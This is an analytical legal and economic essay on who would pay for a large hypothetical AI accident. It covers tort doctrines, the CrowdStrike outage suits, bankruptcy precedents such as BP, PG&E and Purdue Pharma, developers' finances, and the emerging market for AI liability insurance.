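ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the cost of the outage to affected companies at $5.4 billion. This estimate, from Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, covered only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay for 10% to 20% of the loss, or roughly $540 million to $1.1 billion, because large companies had agreed to bear much of any loss themselves and their policies had low limits.

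Insurers can dispute even the insured part of a loss. United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a federal court in Illinois that it owes the airline nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If the insurer is right, some CrowdStrike customers may have privately recovered more than the public rulings suggest.

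Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. It says it lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs and saved $50 million on fuel, a net loss of $500 million, Gizmodo reported. CrowdStrike replied that the parties' contract and Georgia law limited what Delta could claim. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let most of the suit continue in May 2025. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Ellerbe held that this allegation and the CrowdStrike president's admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong" were enough for a claim of gross negligence, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

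Delta has also got past the economic loss rule so far. It argued that CrowdStrike had violated duties outside the contract, such as the duty not to trespass on other people's computers. Ellerbe let the trespass claim and part of a fraud claim proceed as well. But CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, says the company will owe "single-digit millions" at worst, according to TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*. That would be less than 2% of Delta's loss. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reported that the case was still under way in January 2026, and there is no public report of a later ruling.

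The passengers have done worse. Delta estimated that the cancellations affected about 1.3 million people on that airline alone (ASIS International). Travellers brought a class action against CrowdStrike for the cost of new flights, hotel rooms, medication and missed work (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). In June 2025 Judge Robert Pitman, in Texas, dismissed it under the Airline Deregulation Act, a 1978 federal law that overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The suit also sought compensation for stress and physical injuries (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026), so the ruling barred compensation for losses that tort law normally recognises.

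The Fifth Circuit upheld his ruling on the passengers' appeal in May, without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). In September a passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that federal appeals courts disagree about how far the 1978 law extends (Curley, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, 2026). There is no public report that the Court has decided whether to take it.

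These rulings are a weaker guide to AI cases than the similarity between the accidents suggests. The passengers lost because of a law specific to airlines, which would not stop claims over a hospital shutdown. Pitman did not have to decide whether their expenses were pure economic loss. Delta's position is closer to that of an AI developer's business customer. But Delta has a direct contract and can afford years of litigation over $500 million, and most firms disrupted by an AI agent would have neither advantage.

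CrowdStrike's investors also lost money when its market value fell by $25 billion in 11 days. Their claim required proof of intent to defraud, and Judge Pitman dismissed it in January 2026 for lack of such proof but allowed them to try again, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026).

### Harm from a model nobody can identify

After a cyberattack with a downloaded model, victims might have clear physical losses and still not know which developer to sue, whereas everyone knew whose update had crashed the computers in 2024. Victims would have to identify the developer before facing the ordinary problem of proving that its carelessness caused the harm.

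California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had sold the drug, and decades later she could not find out which of them had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each company would pay the part of her damages that matched its share unless it proved that it had not made those pills.

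The approach was fair to the companies because they had all sold the same drug with the same danger. Over many cases, a company with 10% of the market would pay about 10% of the damages, roughly what it would have paid if every victim had known which company made her pills. Courts have been reluctant to extend the approach to products that differ. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns, partly because guns are not identical and their makers had not all sold them with the same degree of care.

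For market-share liability, AI models are more like guns than like DES. The table shows a hypothetical attack, carried out with one of three openly released models, that causes $10 billion in deaths and property damage. Under market-share liability, each developer pays in proportion to its model's downloads. The last column also adjusts for how often each model carries out harmful requests.

| Developer | Share of downloads | Harmful requests carried out | Payment by market share | Payment by share of risk |
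|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | $5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| B | 30% | 10% | $3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| C | 20% | 50% | $2 billion | $7.4 billion |

Under the *Sindell* rule, which divides damages by market share, the developer with the safest model would pay half, and the one with the most dangerous model would pay the least. Dividing damages by the risk each model posed would be fairer, but a court would need reliable tests of every model an attacker might have used.

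Downloads are also a poor measure of an open model's market. One download can serve thousands of users, and people can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and publish the altered version under another name. The original developer might reasonably object to paying for a danger that someone else added. Some developers may also be abroad and beyond the reach of American courts. Because California makes each company pay only its own share, victims would not recover those developers' shares. Market-share liability might still work if several companies had carelessly sold identical copies of one model, since the copies would share the same defect.

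### Harms with no obvious claimant

Convincing fake videos may make people distrust genuine ones. That distrust could seriously harm elections or public health, but nobody in particular would have lost anything a court could value, and federal courts dismiss suits over grievances the whole public shares. A state can sometimes sue on the public's behalf, as California has over the attack on Hugging Face, but there is no accepted way to calculate damages for lost trust.

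Tort law would not compensate a worker who loses her job to an AI system, because she has suffered no legal wrong. In 1410, the masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and driven fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12. They lost because competition was lawful even when it caused them losses. The same reasoning protects a developer whose model does accounting more cheaply than accountants. Widespread job losses could cost far more than $60 billion, but they would result from AI working as its makers intended, and governments would have to deal with them through unemployment benefits or taxes.

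### What remains of the $60 billion

Only the $10 billion for deaths and property damage is clearly the kind of loss courts compensate, but some of the $50 billion in lost income might be recoverable too. The developer's direct customers could sue under their contracts, up to any cap in those contracts. A few firms could benefit from a rule like New Jersey's. Others might argue that an agent that disables a company's software has damaged the company's property, which would let the company recover the resulting lost income as part of its damages. Courts have not settled whether software and data count as property for this purpose.

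Even if a tenth of the $50 billion fell within one of these exceptions, tort law would recognise claims for $15 billion, a quarter of the total. The drivers, shops and suppliers who lost the other $45 billion would bear that loss themselves, even if they could prove the developer was careless.

### How Congress changed the rule for oil spills

Congress has made pure economic loss recoverable for oil spills. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Under the *Robins* rule, most businesses that lost income when oil spoiled someone else's property had no claim, although some courts had made an exception for commercial fishermen.

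The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes those responsible for a spill pay "any claimant" for lost profits and reduced earning capacity caused by damage to property or natural resources. A hotel can therefore claim for cancelled bookings when oil covers a public beach, even if no oil reaches the hotel, and it doesn't have to prove negligence. BP paid businesses billions of dollars for lost income after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

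The Act still leaves some losses uncompensated. After the 2010 spill, the federal government temporarily stopped deep-water drilling in the Gulf, and companies that lost work as a result sought compensation from BP. In 2016 a federal judge rejected their claims because the government's decision, not damage from the oil, had caused their losses.

A statute for AI accidents could similarly let people recover income they lost because an AI system disabled somebody else's computers. It would be harder to write than one for oil spills, because a software failure can affect customers anywhere rather than within a visible area. To keep the number of claims manageable, Congress could limit them to firms that dealt directly with a business whose computers were disabled, or exclude the first few days of lost income.

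In the invented accident, a statute without such limits would raise the recoverable loss from about $10 billion to $60 billion. When Congress widened the rights of oil spill victims in the 1990 Act, it also capped what most oil companies owe for a spill, though a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules can lose the cap. A fund financed mainly by a tax on oil can pay claims that the company does not. An AI statute without a comparable fund would give the shops and drivers a valid claim against a developer that might be unable to pay it.

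## Whether AI developers could pay the judgments

A court can order a company to pay more than it owns, but nobody can collect the difference, so some victims go unpaid. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that a company that could owe more than it owns spends too little on safety, as in Ramakrishnan's examples. It also takes on too much risky activity and buys too little insurance.

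Suppose a developer has $20 billion, no insurance, and a 1% chance of causing an accident that leads to $60 billion of valid claims. The expected harm is $600 million, but the developer expects to pay only $200 million because it cannot lose more than its $20 billion. It would therefore accept the risk for an expected profit of $400 million, even though the expected harm is greater.

The developer has little reason to insure itself fully, either. An insurer would have to charge at least $600 million for complete cover, and two-thirds of that would pay for losses the developer could never have paid itself. A cautious company might buy some cover anyway. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold that much, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. His company sells such policies,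 so he may be overstating the demand.

### What the developers have

The best public information about a leading developer's finances comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public. On 30 June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments (Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*). Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves (Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). The share sale in November was expected to raise another $79.4 billion for Anthropic (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

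Anthropic could therefore have paid the hypothetical accident's entire $60 billion loss in June and had $71.7 billion left. At the end of 2025, it could have paid about a third, since it had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

Much of the new money is already committed. By November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because their amounts were not fixed (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026)). Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic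 Files Its S-1*. Thezvi's piece also reports that the company's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade.

Most of the money under these commitments falls due over many years, as suppliers provide the computing, and Anthropic expects to pay much of it from sales. The commitments do not stop a victim who wins in court from collecting from the company's cash. But a developer that spent its cash on damages might miss payments to its suppliers, lose the computing its products run on, and have less revenue to compensate the remaining victims.

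Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It adds that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the warnings are not a forecast. Still, a company has no obvious reason to understate its insurance coverage to investors.

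The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025. That is 3% of the $10 billion in deaths and property damage in the hypothetical accident. OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, drawn from about $60 billion of investors' money. At best, self-insurance keeps a company from spending some of its money before victims need it, but it does not increase the total the company can pay.

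Anthropic has already paid for one large legal settlement partly out of its own resources. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported insurance coverage, but only about 7% of the cash Anthropic held at the end of that year. It is a poor guide to whether a developer could pay for an accident, because the number of books was known and Anthropic could spread the payments over two years.

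Google, Meta and Microsoft differ from the two younger companies mainly in their profits. In their 2025 financial years, Google's parent Alphabet earned about $132 billion, Microsoft about $102 billion and Meta about $60 billion. At that rate, Alphabet could cover the whole hypothetical loss with less than six months' profit, and Meta with about a year's. Anthropic had its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, and Observer reports a small operating loss in the third. Anthropic could pay one very large judgment but might struggle to pay another the next year.

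If an AI developer could not pay a judgment in full, victims could not normally collect the rest from a rich shareholder. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, but that does not make it responsible for OpenAI's debts. Victims would have to show that Microsoft itself had done something wrong, for example as a deployer.

Small developers would run out of money much sooner. A start-up with $50 million that released the agent in the hypothetical accident could pay half a cent for each dollar of deaths and property damage. Shavell's argument applies fully to such a start-up, but it would apply to a company with $130 billion only in the very largest disasters.

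### Why a valuation is not money for victims

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its IPO, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). After the shares began trading, its value was about $2 trillion (Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic received none of the extra half a trillion dollars, because a valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and those shares belong to investors.

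A company can raise money by selling new shares, as Anthropic did, but this works badly after a disaster. Suppose victims have $60 billion of valid claims against a developer whose cash and business are together worth $40 billion. If an investor put in another $10 billion, the company would be worth $50 billion, but it would owe all of that to the victims. The new shares would be worth nothing, so the investor would not buy them.

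The developer's share price would probably have collapsed by then anyway. BP's fell by more than half in the two months or so after its oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Shares in PG&E, the California electricity company, fell from about $48 to under $9 in the ten weeks after one of its power lines started the Camp Fire in November 2018. An AI developer's shares might fall faster, because its customers can switch to another model in an afternoon.

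The valuation does matter for deterrence. Shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose far more than its cash, so they have good reason to want managers to avoid an accident that could destroy it. This weakens Shavell's argument as applied to the largest developers. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so the prospect of damage beyond that amount gives them no further incentive. A high share price before an accident also doesn't compensate the victims afterward.

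### What the invented accident's victims would collect

Suppose the developer in the invented accident has $20 billion of available assets, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and $300 million of insurance that covers the accident. It could pay up to $20.3 billion. The table shows what victims would receive if they won every valid claim. The first three rows leave out legal costs and other creditors.

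| Situation | Valid claims by victims | Victims receive | Per dollar of valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and property damage only | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1.00 |
| Plus a tenth of the lost income | $15 billion | $15 billion | $1.00 |
| All losses recoverable | $60 billion | $20.3 billion | 34 cents |
| All losses, after $3 billion for secured lenders and bankruptcy costs | $60 billion | $17.3 billion | 29 cents |
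| All losses, with $60 billion of suppliers' claims for broken contracts | $60 billion | $10.15 billion | 17 cents |

The last row assumes that the developer abandons its computing contracts in bankruptcy. Its suppliers can then claim damages, and those claims rank equally with the victims'. For a company with commitments as large as Anthropic's, suppliers could easily be the biggest group of creditors.

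Under current law, then, this developer could pay. The economic loss rule, which bars most claims for lost income, would leave far more of the harm uncompensated than the developer's lack of money would. If Congress let everyone recover lost income but provided no other money, the developer's lack of money would become the larger problem. The families and property owners would have to share $20.3 billion with the shops and drivers, and would collect about $3.4 billion of their $10 billion instead of the full amount they could collect under current law.

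Congress could avoid this by ranking claims for deaths and property damage first. Those claimants would still receive their full $10 billion, and the remaining $10.3 billion would pay about 21 cents for each dollar of lost income. In either case, most of the $50 billion in lost income would remain unpaid.

### How courts handle thousands of claims

The invented accident could produce well over 1,500 suits, and no court system would try them all separately. When similar suits are pending in several federal courts, a panel of judges can send them to one judge for pretrial proceedings. This is called multidistrict litigation, and it lets the lawyers collect the developer's documents once and the judge rule once on shared legal questions. Suits in state courts have to be coordinated separately, as California has done with the ChatGPT cases.

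The judge often holds a few trials of typical cases, known as bellwethers, whose verdicts help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Nearly all the others then settle. In 2007, for example, after more than a dozen trials, the drug company Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to end most of about 27,000 suits over its painkiller Vioxx. Merck did not want to pay billions and still face the strongest cases, so the agreement allowed it to withdraw if fewer than 85% of eligible claimants accepted.

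This works if the company can pay. But with $60 billion of claims and $20.3 billion to pay them, the first third of victims to win their cases could collect in full and leave nothing for the rest. Companies once tried to solve this with a compulsory class action, in which every victim would have to accept a share of a limited fund. The Supreme Court made that very difficult in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), an asbestos case. Bankruptcy has therefore become the usual way to divide a company's money when it can't fully compensate everyone it injured.

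A large bankruptcy with mass claims tends to go like this:

- The company files, and almost all suits against it stop.
- The court sets a deadline for victims to submit their claims, and may estimate the total.
- The company and its creditors negotiate a plan, on which the creditors vote. A group accepts if more than half of those voting, holding at least two-thirds of the money owed to those who vote, are in favour.
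- The company pays cash, shares or both into a trust for the victims and goes on with its business, free of their claims.
- The trust values each claim and pays a percentage of it, which can rise or fall as the trustees learn how many valid claims there are.

Even solvent companies have tried to use this arrangement. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for cancer claims over talcum powder into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because the subsidiary could call on its parent for money and so was not in financial distress. Two later attempts also failed. A developer with $130 billion would probably face the same objection if it tried this with $10 billion of claims.

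### BP after Deepwater Horizon

BP is an example of a defendant rich enough to pay. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP paid its first claims within weeks. In June, under pressure from the White House, it promised $20 billion for a compensation fund, although federal law might have capped its liability for damages at $75 million.

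The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the main claims office, which opened in August 2010. In about 18 months it processed more than a million claims and paid over $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses. Claimants who gave up the right to sue could get a quick payment with little further proof, set at $5,000 for individuals and $25,000 for businesses. The office refused many claims for lack of evidence, and independent auditors later found that it had wrongly rejected or underpaid about 7,300 claimants, who received another $64 million.

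A court-supervised settlement replaced the office in 2012. BP first expected it to cost $7.8 billion, but it cost several billion more, and some business claims took most of the decade to resolve. Claimants who qualified received the full amount set by the settlement's formulas, whereas a bankrupt company would have paid them a fixed percentage of what it owed.

By early 2018 BP put its total bill for the spill, including the clean-up and fines, at about $65 billion before tax, roughly four times its 2009 profit. It suspended its dividend, sold about $38 billion of oilfields and other assets, and agreed to spread some of its payments to governments over as long as 18 years. BP could do this because people kept buying its oil. A developer whose model had just shut down the country's hospitals could not count on keeping its customers, and it would have fewer assets to sell. Many developers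 rent their computing power, and the weights of a model that has just caused a disaster may be hard to sell.

### PG&E's Fire Victim Trust

The power company PG&E is an example of a defendant that could not pay. Its equipment started several California wildfires, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California can make a power company pay for property its lines burn even if the company was not careless. PG&E had about $1.4 billion of insurance for the Camp Fire and estimated that its total liabilities could exceed $30 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

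PG&E's bankruptcy plan, which took effect in July 2020, divided $25.5 billion. Insurers that had already paid their own customers' claims got $11 billion, local governments got $1 billion, and a Fire Victim Trust for everyone else got $13.5 billion. The insurers were paid entirely in cash, but half of the trust's money was in PG&E shares, which the plan valued at $6.75 billion. Those shares were worth a little over $4 billion on the day the trust received them. The trust then owned more than a fifth of PG&E, so the amount victims recovered depended on the company's share price.

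| | BP | PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Company's condition | Solvent | In bankruptcy from January 2019 to July 2020 |
| Money set aside for victims | $20 billion at first, more as claims grew | $13.5 billion, half of it in shares |
| First compensation | Within weeks | About two years after the Camp Fire |
| Share of approved amounts paid | All | 30% at first, 70% by 2024 |

PG&E had paid for a $105 million emergency fund in 2019, but the trust only began making payments around the end of 2020. That year it spent about $51 million on overhead and paid victims about $7 million. A new trust has to hire staff and write rules before it can value houses. The ratio improved later, but people living in trailers had to wait. The trust first paid 30% of each approved claim and raised the percentage in steps. Selling the last of its shares at the end of 2023, after the price had recovered, helped it reach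 70%.

That is about twice the 34 cents in the hypothetical accident, and PG&E had advantages that an AI developer would lack. Californians could not easily buy their electricity from anyone else, and regulators allow a utility to charge enough to stay in business. A trust set up to compensate an AI developer's victims might also hold shares in the company. The victims would then recover the most if the company quickly returned to selling powerful models, though some of them would surely rather see it closed down.

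BP's approach paid victims sooner and paid them more than PG&E's did, but it was not available to PG&E's victims because PG&E did not have the money. A compensation fund set up after an accident can pay as quickly as BP's only if someone solvent finances it.

### What *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* changed

Victims could often sue parties other than the bankrupt company. After the hypothetical accident, they might have claims against the developer's executives, the cloud company that ran the agent, or the businesses that deployed it. Some of these parties would gladly pay into a trust if doing so ended every claim against them. Before 2024, some courts let bankruptcy plans end these claims in return for such payments, including the claims of victims who objected.

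Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company over roughly a decade. They did not file for bankruptcy themselves, but they offered to contribute up to $6 billion to the company's bankruptcy plan if the plan ended opioid suits against them, including suits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. More than 95% of the creditors who voted approved the plan, though fewer than a fifth of those eligible voted.

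In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected Purdue's bankruptcy plan by five votes to four. It held that the bankruptcy code does not let a court take away victims' claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless the victims consent. A bankrupt company can still free itself of claims through a plan, and the ruling did not disturb a special law that lets courts bar some claims against others in asbestos cases. The Court didn't decide what counts as consent, and lower courts disagree about whether a victim consents by failing to return an opt-out form.

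The dissenting judges' fear that victims would lose the Sacklers' money did not come true. In 2025 the family agreed to pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years as part of a $7.4 billion settlement, which protects them only from people who accept it. A bankruptcy judge approved the new plan that November. One case doesn't prove that other defendants will also pay more, and the Sacklers had unusually strong reasons to settle because nearly every state had sued them.

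Suppose the cloud company in the invented accident offered the victims' trust $10 billion. Under the older practice, a plan might have bound all 300 families after a vote. Now a family that thinks it has a strong case against the company can refuse and sue. That protects the family but makes the settlement less valuable to the company, which may offer less or, like Merck, make its offer conditional on nearly everyone signing.

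## Whether private insurance will grow to cover the losses

Liability insurance can pay victims after a developer runs out of money, but insurers do not yet sell AI companies nearly enough to cover a large accident. Experts disagree about whether they ever will. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predict that concerns about insuring AI liability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". The think tank CSIS argues that insurers are retreating from AI and that the market will not repair itself quickly.

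### The case for optimism

Abraham and Sharkey point out that businesses already have some insurance against AI liability because many of their ordinary policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. For example, a business's general liability policy covers injuries and property damage that the business causes to others. If an AI-guided robot in a warehouse injured a visitor, the warehouse's policy would normally pay, just as it would if an employee had hit the visitor with a forklift.

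Other policies may cover other AI losses. According to *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) by Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. Cyber or property insurance may cover income a business loses when a logistics platform fails.

Whether silent coverage will pay for a loss is uncertain until somebody files a claim. CSIS reports that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of suits over social media addiction. General liability policies cover accidents, and an insurer can argue that harm from a company's deliberate choices in designing its software was not an accident. Insurers could make the same argument against a chatbot developer.

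Abraham and Sharkey also expect insurers to sell more affirmative coverage, which expressly names the AI losses it covers. Cyber insurance began the same way, with very small policies, and they say it is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That figure is probably too high, since the reinsurer Munich Re put worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion in 2024. But the market has clearly grown a great deal.

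They advise courts and insurers to consider each kind of AI liability separately. An insurer that cannot price copyright claims against a developer may still be able to price injuries from warehouse robots. This approach is a useful answer to broad claims that AI is uninsurable, because the harms AI can cause range from a chatbot's rude reply to a national hospital shutdown.

Many businesses want to buy insurance against AI risks. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, published a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% wanted coverage for risks from generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The association cautions that the second figure is surprisingly high. Respondents did not have to commit to paying the higher premium, and more than 60% of those at medium and large firms thought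 their existing policies already covered these risks.

### The new policies

Insurers have begun to sell affirmative coverage without government help. The table shows three of the larger products, as CSIS and Hindustan Times describe them.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by an AI model, for example when its accuracy falls below an agreed level | $50 million |
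| Armilla AI | Underperforming models, false answers and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses from AI systems that pass tests against the company's own standard | $50 million |

Munich Re's HSB division launched a policy for small and medium businesses in March 2026, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. The policy covers injuries from AI-controlled machines, property damage caused by AI-generated instructions, and harm from AI-written advertising.

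A $50 million limit is enough for most ordinary business claims, but it would cover 0.5% of the $10 billion in losses from deaths and property damage in the hypothetical accident. If the limit doubled every year, it would take almost eight years to reach $10 billion. A large developer can combine policies from several insurers, but even OpenAI's reported coverage is far below $10 billion.

A policy's wording can matter as much as its limit. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* found that some AI policies cover only a model the customer has declared, and only for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. Read literally, that exclusion could apply to most modern AI models, since even their developers cannot fully explain what they do.

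### Permission to exclude AI

Some specialist insurers are adding AI coverage, but many large insurers have obtained the right to remove it. Most American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the Office introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, listed in National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

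| Form | What an insurer can remove with it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation, from a general liability policy |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, from a general liability policy |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage from products and finished work, where a business insures these under a separate policy |

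Suppose a factory follows an AI-generated instruction, and the resulting fire destroys the building next door. The factory's insurer could refuse to pay the neighbour's claim if it had added CG 40 47 to the policy, but would still have to pay if it had added CG 40 48.

Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. One from W.R. Berkley excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS. A business could lose its coverage, including the insurer's help with its legal defence, because the claimant's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. A lawyer who wanted the insurer to pay would have good reason to leave AI out, but that would be hard in a suit against an AI developer.

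CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and, citing the news site The Information, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. That is about 48 per state, and the total is large partly because insurers file separately in each one.

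These numbers don't measure how many businesses have lost coverage. An approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but a customer's coverage changes only if the insurer attaches the exclusion to that customer's policy, usually at the annual renewal. AIG has said it has no plans to use its exclusion, and a spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

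Customers can also resist AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, head of insurance broking at Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer imposes an exclusion. Marsh's objection is unsurprising, since brokers work for the buyers of insurance, but an insurer that ignores it could lose a lot of business.

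That pressure works best while AI claims are small. After a disaster, every insurer would have a reason to use its exclusion at the next renewal, and clients would be unable to get the coverage elsewhere. More insurance might therefore be available to victims of the first large accident than to victims of the next one. Verisk is also considering a further exclusion for AI agents.

### What makes a risk insurable

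In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. They fall into three groups:

- Actuarial: losses happen at random; the largest possible loss is bearable; the average loss is moderate; losses are frequent enough to estimate; and the insurer knows roughly what the customer knows about the risk.
- Market: customers can afford an adequate premium, and the policy's limit is acceptable to both sides.
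- Social: the insurance is consistent with public policy, and the law allows it.

Private insurers can cover house fires because fires are common enough for insurers to know how often they occur, an inspector can check the wiring, and one burnt house rarely threatens an insurer's survival.

Generative AI does much worse. According to CSIS, the Geneva Association found that it violated three criteria, had difficulty with five and satisfied one. In its summary, the association identifies the three failures as the largest possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry, meaning that customers know more about the risk than insurers do. The association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion.

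CSIS illustrates the problem with average losses by comparing Air Canada's chatbot, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But a wide range of losses doesn't by itself make a risk hard to price. Car accidents range from scratched paint to multiple deaths, and insurers price them easily because they have millions of past claims to study. Insurers don't have a long record for each kind of AI claim. A misleading chatbot and the mass downloading of pirated books also have little in common apart from the technology, so Abraham and Sharkey would tell an insurer to price them separately.

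Poor information is harder to overcome. A customer may take less care with its AI once it has insurance (moral hazard), and the businesses with the riskiest AI may be the most eager to buy (adverse selection). If an insurer charges everyone the average price, careful firms leave, the average risk rises, and the insurer has to raise the price. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2025 and found that insurers often could not tell whether a client used AI in its ordinary business.

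AIUC tries to solve this by requiring its customers to pass tests, which outside assessors repeat every quarter. The approach is promising for an agent with a known job, such as hospital scheduling, but less useful for a general model, which may pass every test and then fail at something nobody thought to test.

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, examines evidence available to insurers: AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings with state regulators. Misinformation dominated the incidents, and the lawsuits were concentrated in intellectual property. These records may help an insurer price the risk of a false chatbot answer or a copyright claim, but they offer little help in pricing the risk of a hospital shutdown.

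The filings are also limited as evidence about the largest risks, because RAND studied the admitted market, meaning state-licensed insurers whose policy forms regulators generally review. Companies with unusual risks often buy from "surplus lines" insurers, which are largely exempt from that review. RAND's sample is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary business can buy than to what a leading AI developer can.

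### Thousands of claims from one model

Even an insurer that knew the exact probability of an accident would have trouble paying claims if all its customers had accidents at the same time. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in any year. On average, it would face ten claims a year, totaling $100 million.

If the claims are independent, the total will stay close to the average of $100 million a year. It will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years, so an insurer with $200 million available is fairly safe. If all 1,000 firms instead depend on one model, and the 1% is the chance that this model fails, the average is the same, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

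The insurer's investors have to provide whatever the premiums do not cover. If they want an average return of 10% a year on the money they put at risk, the premiums would be as follows.

| How the 1,000 firms use AI | Money the insurer needs available | Annual premium per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $200 million | About $109,000 |
| Four models that fail independently, each used by 250 firms | $2.5 billion | About $318,000 |
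| One model used by every firm | $10 billion | $1 million |

Each firm's expected loss is $100,000 a year in every row. If the firms all share one model, each would have to pay ten times that amount for insurance, and many would rather go without.

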